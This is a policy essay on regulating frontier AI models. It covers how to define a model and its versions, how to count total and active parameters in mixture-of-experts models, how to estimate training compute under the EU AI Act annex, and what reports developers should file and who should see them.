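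A quantised copy stores the same parameters at lower precision, which makes the file smaller and the model cheaper to run. The Indian company Gnani.AI plans one for its Evon model, which has 31.75 billion parameters. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the copy takes up 32 gigabytes, half the size it would be at two bytes per parameter, and that its average score across 32 benchmarks is almost unchanged. The lifecycle rule is clearly right in this case. A regulator that estimated the parameter count from the file size, assuming two bytes per parameter, would get half the true number.

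Developers also merge models by averaging their weights. If a provider merges two fine-tuned versions from its own pre-training run, the result is another version. If the weights come from two different runs, the merged model has two starting points, and the rule doesn't specify which one applies, though the guidelines require the provider to count the compute behind all the merged weights. The simplest solution is to treat such a merger as a new model and name both parent models.

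Distillation is the hardest case for the rule. V4-Flash had its own pre-training run, so it is a separate model from V4-Pro, however much they have in common. DeepSeek made its small R1 models by training finished models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers. The small R1 models trace back to Alibaba's and Meta's pre-training runs, and DeepSeek counts as an outside modifier. A provider can also delete parts of its own large model and retrain the rest with the original as teacher. The resulting small model has no pre-training run of its own, so a literal reading of the rule would make it a version of its parent, and one entry would have two very different sizes. A separate entry seems better.

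Lawyers have found this confusing too. The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines as adding the original model's compute to that of a distilled model, but the annex to the guidelines lists the compute used to train the original model among the things a provider may leave out.

Some products put several models under one name. At its launch in August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each question. A mixture-of-experts model also has a router, but it chooses parts of the network for each token, and none of those parts could answer a question alone. By the test Sun and colleagues propose, the mixture is one model and GPT-5 is a system containing several. If OpenAI made its fast and slow models from the same pre-training run, which outsiders can't tell, the EU rule would count them as one model. V4's two ways of answering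 are settings of one model. Reports organised by product name would get both cases wrong.

### When another company changes the model

Gnani built Evon on a model that NVIDIA had pre-trained. The lifecycle rule applies only to a model's original provider, so it doesn't cover Gnani's work. An outside company becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, this test never applies to the original provider, however much it retrains its model.

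When an outsider continues training the same model, the parameters cancel out of the comparison and only the number of tokens matters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so an outsider could train it on another 4.9 trillion before becoming a provider. If the outsider doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit for a model without systemic risk is instead a third of 10^23 FLOP. With V3, an outsider would reach that after about 150 billion tokens, some 33 times sooner. Developers who keep their training figures secret can therefore cause companies that build on their models to become providers after much less training.

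DLA Piper objects that a compute threshold of one third is too high, because it has seen institutions use modest data and far less compute to change what an open-weight model can do. The criticism is fair, since the test is meant to detect significant change. But the test does keep thousands of small fine-tuners out of the regime, which was the Commission's other aim.

### Counting every release instead

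A regulator could avoid most of these puzzles by requiring developers to list every version they release. Outsiders could compare the list with what is on sale, and after an accident everyone would know which version was involved. V3, R1 and the March update would be three entries, so the jump in reasoning ability would be visible.

Counting each published version as a separate model would make the number of entries depend on developers' release habits. A developer that publishes a model and five compressed versions of it would file six reports, while one that updates a single hosted model without announcing it would file one. Versions used only internally would not appear.

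California's SB 53 takes a middle course. It requires a transparency report for a new frontier model and for a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but doesn't define substantial. Pacchiardi and colleagues offer a way to measure it. Testers score the old and new versions on a set of broad capabilities and add up the differences, ignoring their signs:

d = Σ |C_old,i − C_new,i|

C_i is the score on capability i. If the sum d exceeds a value chosen by policymakers, the version counts as different. Small changes in the same direction add up in d, so a developer could not avoid a new report by dividing a big improvement into ten small ones. This works only if testers compare each version with the last one reported, not the last one released.

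A reporting rule can combine the two approaches. It can define a model by its pre-training run, have developers list the versions under that model, and require a new report when behaviour has changed enough.

### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so it has only one count. A mixture-of-experts model has two. Mixtral 8x7B, the example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. It has eight experts in each layer and sends each token to two of them. If S is the number of shared parameters and E the number belonging to one expert across all layers, both in billions, then

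S + 8E = 47
S + 2E = 13

so E is about 5.7 and S about 1.7. The "8x7B" in the name suggests 56 billion, which is neither count.

Adding experts increases a model's total parameter count but barely changes the number of parameters used per token. In *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a small test model with 16 experts has 419 million parameters and one with 32 has 759 million, but both use about 122 million per token.

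DeepSeek-V3 shows how much depends on the choice. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) breaks the model down layer by layer, and the pieces add up as follows:

- Each of 58 layers holds 257 experts of 44 million parameters, plus about 0.19 billion for other functions. That is 11.5 billion a layer, or 667.4 billion together.
- Three ordinary layers add 1.75 billion.
- Two vocabulary tables, one for input and one for output, add 1.85 billion.

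DeepSeek-V3 has 671.0 billion parameters in total. For each token, each of its 58 expert layers runs only nine experts, eight that the router picks and one that is always on. Each of these layers therefore uses about 0.585 billion parameters, and together they use 33.9 billion. The three ordinary layers and the output table bring the active count to 36.6 billion, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives as 37 billion.

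The usual approximation for training compute, 6PD, then yields two answers:

- with total parameters, 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP
- with active parameters, 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, lies between the two estimates. Only the lower one can be right, because idle experts do no arithmetic. The hardware figures confirm this. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H800s, according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), or roughly 10^10 chip-seconds. The higher estimate would require each chip to perform about 6 × 10^15 operations a second, three times its peak speed even at 8-bit precision. The lower estimate requires about a third of the chip's 16-bit peak, which is normal.

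The European Commission defines P in this formula as the total number of parameters. It offers the formula only for some dense models, whose total and active parameter counts are equal. A provider that applied it to V3 would overstate the compute 18-fold. The Commission could fix this by adding one sentence.

Newer open-weight models have the same problem. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) publishes all three figures for a model from a much smaller company, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives the token counts for DeepSeek's V4 models. The compute columns use 6PD and cover only pre-training.

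| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP from active count | FLOP from total count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

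All four models fall below the EU threshold based on their active parameters and above it based on their total parameters. V4-Pro would also exceed the American states' threshold of 10^26 on the total count. On the active count, which is the correct one, V4-Pro is 3% short of the EU threshold before any post-training, so a modest amount of later training would take it over.

The total parameter count still determines how much memory a model takes up, because the next token may need any of the experts. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion parameters per token but stores 2.4 trillion, and NVIDIA says it needs data-centre-scale hardware.

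The total is also the better guide to how much knowledge a model can store. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Mixtral matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 but took only as much compute to run as a 13-billion-parameter model. The total is an upper limit, however, and a model may not have had enough training to reach it. The 32-expert model in *Does the Mixer Matter?* was trained on about 25 tokens per active parameter but only 4 per stored parameter, so much of its extra capacity probably went unused.

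### Embeddings, adapters and helper models

Even the active count needs a convention. The input table, or embedding, has a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A model looks up only one row for each token it reads, which takes almost no arithmetic, but it multiplies by the whole output table to choose its next token. An active count used to estimate compute should therefore include the output table but not the input table. Raj and colleagues follow this convention and report 3.31 billion active parameters for Evon. Including the input table would raise the figure by 13%, to 3.75 billion. Gnani also added 32,000 tokens to the vocabulary it inherited from NVIDIA, which created 172 million new parameters, so a report needs to state which version of a model its count describes.

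A few models use the same parameters more than once. Raschka writes in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that Nanbeige 4.2 3B runs each token through the same 22 layers twice. This doubles the arithmetic in those layers without adding parameters. An active parameter count meant for estimating compute should include these parameters twice, while the total should include them once.

Adapters are small sets of extra parameters that a developer trains and attaches to a frozen model. Sun and colleagues treat them as part of the model, since an adapter does nothing alone. A company that hosts one model with a thousand customers' adapters should not have to report a thousand models, so it makes sense to report the base model once and give the number and size of the adapters separately. If the developer merges an adapter into the main weights, the parameter count returns to what it was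 before the adapter was added. Where customers fine-tune a model through the provider's service, the European Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified the model.

How a helper model should be counted depends on what it does. A reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, isn't part of the finished product, so it doesn't belong in the product's count. A safety filter that screens answers can run alone, so it is a separate model in the same system. Some helpers come in the same file as the main model. DeepSeek reported 671 billion parameters for V3, but the published file contains 685 billion, because it includes a 14-billion-parameter module that predicts an extra token ahead. An inspector who counted the file without knowing this would think that DeepSeek had reported the wrong number.

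### A definition that a regulator could adopt

The following wording keeps the EU's starting point and fills the gaps:

1. A model is a set of trained parameters, with the architecture needed to run them, that originates in one large pre-training run. Parts that can produce an output only together are one model. Parts that can each do so alone are separate models, even under one product name, unless they are versions under clause 2.
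2. Later versions by the same developer, or on its behalf, belong to the same model. The developer lists each version that it releases or uses internally, and groups copies that differ only in numerical precision.
3. A smaller model made by distillation or by removing parts is a separate model, as is a merger of weights from different pre-training runs. Its entry names every parent.
4. A version by another developer is a separate model if the changes exceed a set share of the original compute or a set change in tested capability.
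5. The total parameter count includes every distinct trained number that the model stores, including all experts and both vocabulary tables. The developer lists adapters and optional helper modules separately.
6. The active parameter count is the average number of parameters that take part in the arithmetic for one token. It counts repeated use each time and leaves out input-table lookups.

Under these clauses, DeepSeek would file one entry for V3, with R1 and the March update listed as versions of it. The entry would list 671 billion total parameters, 36.6 billion active parameters and a 14-billion-parameter helper module.

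## How to estimate training compute

Developers have to calculate training compute because nothing in a data centre records it as a single figure. They can calculate it from the chips they used or from the model's design, and either way they must decide which operations count as training. The annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines contains the most detailed official instructions on how to do the calculation and which operations to count.

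Providers need a compute estimate early because the duty to notify the European Commission can begin before training does. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run, and a notification should give the estimate to two significant figures and describe the method. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 operations has to keep tracking its compute during training and after release, in case the total later crosses that threshold.

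The annex appears to be unchanged since 2025. At the start of May 2026, the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) was still dated 18 July 2025 and listed no revision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm note from July, gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but it describes the old criterion, so it probably refers to the 2025 text. Calls for change have focused on the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

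### Working from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

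The annex applies this to a language model with 1 billion parameters, which it calls Model H. Training took 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, or 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds, which is N × L. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation:

C = (1.33 × 10^9) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The annex gives the result as 6.5 × 10^23, well above the threshold of 10^23 for a general-purpose model.

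A developer can look up how many chip-hours it used and the chips' peak speed, so most of the uncertainty is in utilisation, U. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilisation between 20% and 60%. In that range, training Model H took between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

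Even the bottom of that range may be too high. By the usual 6PD approximation, a model with 1 billion parameters would need about 108 trillion tokens to use 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, three times as many as any other language model in the annex. The Commission doesn't name Model H, but its size and chip-hours match Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. Those figures give about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the threshold. Either the chips averaged about 5% of their peak speed, or many of the hours went on other work, such as running the larger models whose outputs Meta used as training targets. Errors in assumed utilisation can evidently be large enough to change a model's legal status.

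H has to be the chip's peak speed for the number format the developer used, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Utilisation has to be the share of that peak speed the chip achieved. In common monitoring tools, the same word means the share of time a chip was doing anything at all, which can be close to 100% on a chip running at a third of its peak. The annex asks for "GPU utilisation" but doesn't define it.

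### Working from the architecture

The other method counts the operations in one full pass through the model, forwards and backwards, and multiplies by the number of passes. For a dense language model this reduces to 6PD, which the Commission uses for six of its eight examples. (For a mixture-of-experts model, P has to be the active parameters.)

The 6PD approximation leaves out most of the computation for attention, which relates each token to the ones before it. That computation grows with the length of the text. According to a footnote in the annex, the approximation is safe when the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the context length, the number of tokens the model reads at once. This test is useless as written, because even for a model that reads a million tokens at once, the threshold is only about 83,000 parameters. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", the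 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and others that the annex cites, instead compares context length with the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than the parameter count.

In practice the simple formula's error has usually been small. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with only about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000 tokens. For this model, Erben and colleagues compare the simple formula's result of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, and the simple result is about 6% lower. A developer that trained mainly on very long texts would need the detailed count.

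Training an adapter on top of frozen weights also changes the multiplier, from six operations per parameter per token to about four for each frozen parameter, because the developer doesn't need to calculate how those weights should change.

### Choosing between them

The architecture method is more reliable before training, because the plan already specifies the parameters and tokens, while the hardware method relies on a forecast of utilisation. It also works well after an ordinary pre-training run. The hardware method suits complicated procedures better because it captures whatever the chips did. But it can't separate operations that count from those that don't when both ran on the same chips, and it misses work done on other companies' chips, such as generating text that the developer bought through an online service.

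Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulation because they consider it simple, applicable to any training technique, and less revealing of how a developer trains its models. They would still have developers report estimates from both methods as a check. Across 23 models with enough public information, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

When the two figures do agree, the agreement may mean little. Developers often calculate utilisation from training speed:

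U = (6 × P × tokens per second) / (N × H)

If a developer puts this U into the hardware formula, N and H cancel out and the answer is 6PD again, so the two figures match even if P or D is wrong. A regulator that wants an independent check has to ask for utilisation measured on the chips.

### What counts as training

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the provider counts "cumulative" compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table shows how the annex applies the cumulative definition. The Commission gives no reason for leaving out parent models, auxiliary models and recomputation, so the reasons in those three rows are inferences.

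| Compute | Must the provider count it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passes that update the model's parameters, including in fine-tuning | Yes | They build the model's capabilities directly |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes | The developer had to generate every sample to find the ones it kept |
| Training weights that the developer later merged or used as a starting point | Yes | The new model inherits what those weights learned |
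| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may be impossible to tell apart from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through the lessons people learn from them |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | The same large run would otherwise count again in every small model made from it |
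| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No | Nobody can say how much of that compute ends up as ability in the final model |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | The provider has already counted the same arithmetic once |

Because discarded samples count towards the total, generating samples can take more compute than training on them. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If the model generates its own samples and they are all the same length, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60, so generation accounts for 77% of the total.

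Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse. They want the rules to treat a company that makes such data the same as one that buys it, though they acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act counts synthetic data generation. The Commission follows the recital, which seems better because a total that omitted three-quarters of the compute would be a poor guide to the model. But a developer that buys private synthetic data will often be unable to find out how much compute was used to generate it, and the annex doesn't explain what to do in that case.

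The exclusion for parent models covers only the compute used to train the parent. If a developer then uses the parent to generate private training data for a smaller model, the compute used to generate that data still counts. If the parent is ten times the size of the new model, generating each token takes about 20 operations per parameter of the new model, more than three times the compute needed to train the new model on that token.

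Merging models can lead to double counting. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model, makes two versions with another 5 × 10^23 each, and averages their weights. Counting the base once gives 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold for systemic risk, but counting it once for each version gives 1.7 × 10^25, which is above it. Erben and colleagues would count the base once, which is surely right because the developer trained it only once, but the annex doesn't specify this.

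### Reinforcement learning

The annex never mentions reinforcement learning, although it has become a large part of how developers train reasoning models. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters so that the better attempts become more likely. Writing the attempts updates no parameters. A rough formula for this stage is

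C ≈ 2PG + 6PD

where G is the number of tokens the model generates and D is the number used in updates. If the developer trains once on every token, generation is only a quarter of the total. It becomes the larger part once the model generates more than three tokens for each one used.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 system for the board game Go, is an extreme case of a model whose training examples took more compute to produce than to train on. It learned by playing against itself and searched through possible continuations before each move. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so producing the examples took more than 99% of the compute.

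The EU rules appear to count the compute used to generate attempts towards the 10^25 threshold, because it contributes to the model's capabilities. Even discarded attempts count, because they are synthetic data that nobody outside the company can see. Erben and colleagues would also count attempts that feed into an update, because these depend on the model's current state and would be of little use for training another model, but they would leave out text that never enters an update. Under the narrower definition for the 10^23 threshold, it is debatable whether generating an attempt contributes "directly" to an update. It is also unclear whether running a reward model to score attempts counts, since the Commission excludes only the compute used to train the reward model.

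How post-training compute is counted mattered little when post-training was small. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learns from example answers, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, they estimate that post-training made up roughly 20% of the total. DeepSeek V4-Pro's pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and adding 1% would leave it below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. With R1's 20% share, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25, and whether the model exceeded the threshold could depend on how much of the compute used to generate text for post-training was counted.

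The Commission could settle most of this by naming reinforcement learning in the annex and stating that the compute used to generate and score every attempt counts.

### The American wording

The US state laws mention reinforcement learning but give little other guidance on how to count compute. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have matching clauses that include "computing for" reinforcement learning. The phrase most naturally covers generating the model's attempts at tasks as well as updating its weights, since the training can't happen without those attempts.

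Neither law mentions synthetic data, merging, failed experiments or a margin of error, and neither prescribes a method. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10^25 operations generating private training data and 8 × 10^25 training on it. The EU's method gives a total of 1.1 × 10^26. A Californian developer could argue that only the 8 × 10^25 counts, which would keep the model below the state's threshold. A state lawyer could answer that the law lists what the total must include but doesn't limit the total to that list. The American wording is clearly broader in one respect, because it covers integer operations and the AI Act doesn't.

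According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the amendment removed that provision. The amended law applies its general compute test to distilled models, as California's law does.

H.R. 8094, the transparency bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts computing "used by the entity" for the original run and for later modifications. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model would therefore count only the computing it used itself. California reaches a similar result less directly, by defining a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold.

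California's Department of Technology could recommend a fuller definition in its annual review. Under the statute, it must aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. A published counting method would help with both.

### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the provider's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends. It also expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties.

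The margin applies to the reported figure, R, so the true figure, T, can be anywhere between 0.7R and 1.3R. The lowest figure a provider can report is therefore

R = T / 1.3

A provider whose true total is 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP can report 9.93 × 10^24, just under the threshold, and stay within the margin. Providers have no reason to overstate their compute, so in practice the threshold becomes 1.3 × 10^25. The lower threshold rises in the same way. The annex's model with 0.6 billion parameters took 1.296 × 10^23 FLOP, but its provider could report 9.97 × 10^22 and fall below that threshold.

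The legal effect is more limited than the arithmetic suggests. The AI Act bases the presumption of systemic risk on the actual amount of computation and allows no margin, and the guidelines aren't binding. A provider that knew its total was 1.29 × 10^25 would have trouble defending the lower figure as its best judgement. A provider that was unsure could defend it, though, and has little reason to become more certain.

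The 30% margin is also small compared with the other errors in a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, 30% equals less than two months of progress. The margin matters mainly for models close to the threshold.

A better rule would have the provider report a range and compare the upper end with the threshold. With an estimate R and a relative error e, the provider would notify the Commission if

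R × (1 + e) > 10^25

The provider in the example above, reporting 9.93 × 10^24 with a 30% error, would have to notify because the upper end of its range is 1.29 × 10^25. As long as the range contains the true figure, the rule covers every model above the threshold. Providers also benefit from measuring carefully. A provider with a 30% error would have to notify from an estimate of about 7.7 × 10^24, while one with a 5% error could go up to 9.5 × 10^24 before having to notify.

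The main drawback is that the rule would cover some models below the threshold. A model estimated at 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP with a 30% error might have used only 5.4 × 10^24. Imposing every systemic-risk duty on these models would be a heavy burden, and the Commission probably couldn't do so through guidelines, because the Act's presumption applies only above 10^25. It would be reasonable for the upper end of the estimate to trigger only a short notice and a duty to measure more precisely. The full duties would depend on the best estimate, which the provider would update during training.

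Developers near the threshold would also be tempted to claim implausibly narrow ranges. To deal with this, the rules could set a default error of 30% and allow a smaller one only if the developer shows measured utilisation and complete token counts.

Erben and colleagues propose averaging the hardware and architecture estimates instead, using the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, a typical gap, the geometric mean is 9.5 × 10^24 and the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10^24. Both averages put the model below the threshold, even though one method puts it above. Averaging may give a better single estimate, but a regulator deciding which models to examine should want to know about this model.

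## What a report should contain and who may read it

A developer may have no duty to report its model's parameter count or training compute, even if it has worked out both correctly. Of the main laws and bills, only the EU AI Act requires a parameter count, and the public cannot see it.

### What the current texts ask for

| Item | EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice form | California's SB 53 | H.R. 8094 |
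|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | At least two significant figures for the AI Office, a size band for national authorities and downstream companies | No | No |
| Active parameters | No separate field | No | No |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures for the AI Office, order of magnitude for national authorities | No | Yes, with the precision left to the FTC |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures for the AI Office, at least one for national authorities | No | A broad description |
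| Training time and energy | Yes, for the authorities | No | No |
| Compute used to run the model | A benchmark figure, for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Risks | Separate duties for systemic-risk models | Summaries of risk assessments, from large developers | Foreseen risks and test results |
| Public access | Not required, apart from a summary of the training content | Yes, with redactions | Partial, as the FTC decides |

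The EU Act has two lists of required information. According to Crowell & Moring's law-firm note *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, Annex XI covers what the AI Office and national authorities may see, and Annex XII covers what goes to downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply, combines the two lists into one form with a tick box for each kind of reader.

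A provider that signs the code must have this form ready when it puts a model on the EU market, but it gives the AI Office items from it only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. Downstream companies should get their part without asking. Recipients must keep the information confidential. The code encourages providers to consider publishing it but doesn't require them to.

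Both annexes list the number of parameters, so the Act appears to entitle downstream companies to the figure as well. But the *Model Documentation Form* gives them only one of eight bands, from 1–500 million up to more than 1 trillion. The band is enough to tell whether a model might run on a laptop, but it doesn't help in comparing the largest models, because DeepSeek V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, Qwen3.8-Max with 2.4 trillion and a future model with 20 trillion would all fall in the top band.

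The form does not give downstream companies a compute figure, although a company that modifies someone else's model needs the original training compute to work out whether it has become a provider itself under the EU rules. Under the code, a downstream company can ask the provider for further information that it needs to comply with the Act, and the provider must normally answer within 14 days, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It would be simpler to add a tick to the form so that downstream companies receive the compute figure.

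The form also has no field for active parameters and doesn't require precise chip-days, and the AI Office would need both to check the reported figures against each other. A provider could mention active parameters in the free-text description of the design. Without them, a regulator who calculated a mixture-of-experts model's compute from its total parameter count would get a figure far too high, as with DeepSeek-V3. The form accepts chip-days to one significant figure, so a provider could enter DeepSeek-V3's roughly 117,000 chip-days as 1 × 10^5. That is an error of 14%, and estimating utilisation could add to it.

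In some other respects, the form is more thorough than any American text. Providers are asked to name any models they modified to make this one and to give evidence of authenticity where available, such as a secure hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so an inspector can use the recorded hash to confirm that the model under test is the one in the report.

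The transparency report in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the codified text of SB 53's disclosure duties, is much shorter. A frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its safety framework. Neither has to disclose the model's size, even relative to its previous model.

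The U.S. House bill H.R. 8094 would have the FTC write the detailed rules. The bill lists eight kinds of information that the rules must include, such as the sources of the training data, the model's past edits, its performance on standard benchmarks and the computing power used to train and operate it. This list looks like a minimum, so the FTC could arguably add a parameter count under its general mandate to improve documentation. A company that built on another covered company's model would link to the original disclosure and report only its own changes.

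The Senate's AI Systems Transparency Act doesn't appear to cover size or compute. Companies would have to update their disclosures when they release new models or make substantial changes, according to WGMD.

None of these texts covers how far AI is building its own successors, the quantity that interests many researchers most at the end of 2026. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would give the federal government a closer view of that work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal complements the recommendation of Governor Newsom's expert panel that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Unlike a parameter count, which describes a finished model, these figures indicate how soon the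 next one may arrive. The quantity is still hard to define, so a first version of the reporting field should ask developers to explain how they calculated their figure.

### When a developer files

The EU is the only one of these jurisdictions where a regulator can hear about a frontier model before training begins, because the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can start when a provider learns that its model will pass 10^25 operations. If a company settles its plan on 1 March, starts training on 1 April and releases the model in August, its notice is due by 15 March, about five months before release.

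The notice gives the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and the method behind it, but the parameter count is optional. The European Commission strongly advises including the count, but only for providers who argue that their model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. These providers must also supply actual or forecast benchmark results, and the systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the provider must notify again when the facts behind the decision change substantially.

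The two-week rule lets a company start training before it sends the notice. A company that finished its plan on Monday could start training on Tuesday and notify the AI Office the following week. The rule also doesn't cover models that stay below the threshold, so the AI Office receives no notice that might prompt it to request their documentation.

California's transparency report is due at or before deployment, so the state may learn about a model on the day customers do. A model that a company uses only internally needs no transparency report, but large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the deadline for reporting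 serious incidents as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Copyright law may soon provide an example of a filing rule between these extremes. The CLEAR Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would require developers to tell the Register of Copyrights which protected works they trained on at least 30 days before a commercial release, according to PetaPixel's *This Bill Would Force AI Companies to Disclose Copyrighted Works* (2026). The Copyright Office would put the notices in a public database. Developers of existing systems would have 30 days to file after the office issued its rules. A regulator could read a filing and ask questions in 30 days, but probably could not test a model thoroughly.

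H.R. 8094 would require transparency before commercial deployment and throughout a model's life, but it leaves the exact dates to the FTC. The agency would have a year to write the rules, and they would take effect 90 days later. Even if Congress passed the bill at once, the first mandatory reports could be about 15 months away. Policy Soup's *H.R. 8094 (119th) Legislative Design* lists the bill as still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

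After a model's release, the main problem is deciding which changes should require a new report. EU providers that follow the code update their documentation for relevant changes, including new versions, and keep the old editions for ten years after the model reaches the market. That archive would let an investigator see what a company claimed at the time of an accident. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version. Each large developer sets its own test for whether a modification is substantial enough, but must publish that test in its framework before applying it.

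A numerical trigger would leave less to judgement. The developer could file again whenever a model's compute or parameter count changes by 10%, or whenever any change takes the model over a threshold. The second condition matters for models like DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose pre-training used about 3% less compute than the EU's systemic-risk threshold, because a change of less than 10% could take them over it.

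### Whether the public should see the counts

The public benefits of disclosure are mostly indirect. Few people choosing a chatbot would gain much from knowing its parameter count, but researchers use parameter and compute figures to estimate how fast algorithms are improving, and governments use those estimates to set thresholds. Without disclosed figures, outsiders can get these numbers wrong. Jared Kaplan said that they had typically overestimated the training compute of Claude models. A legislature that relied on the public estimates would have thought that a threshold of 10^26 covered most of the year's Claude models, when it covered a minority.

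Publication also makes lying riskier. Only a few lawyers and one official may see a confidential filing. Hundreds of engineers at a large developer could read a published figure, and some of them would know if it was wrong. Outside specialists can roughly check it against the model's speed and price.

Trade secrecy is the most serious objection. A model's active parameter count largely determines what it costs to run, at about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^17 operations to read a million tokens, which takes an NVIDIA H100 about 500 seconds at 40% of its peak speed. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the arithmetic costs about 28 cents. A rival or a large customer could compare that with the list price and roughly estimate the developer's margin. The active parameter count and the training compute together also reveal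 roughly how much data the developer used, which is part of its training recipe.

Supporters of disclosure can answer that these figures become less valuable to competitors over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then after two years a competitor needs only a thirty-sixth as much, and the old figures are a poor guide to building a current model. They would still be useful to researchers studying long-term trends. Supporters can also point out that many companies already publish this information. DeepSeek and Arcee, for example, give total parameters, active parameters and tokens. This second argument is weaker because both companies release their weights, so anyone could count the parameters.

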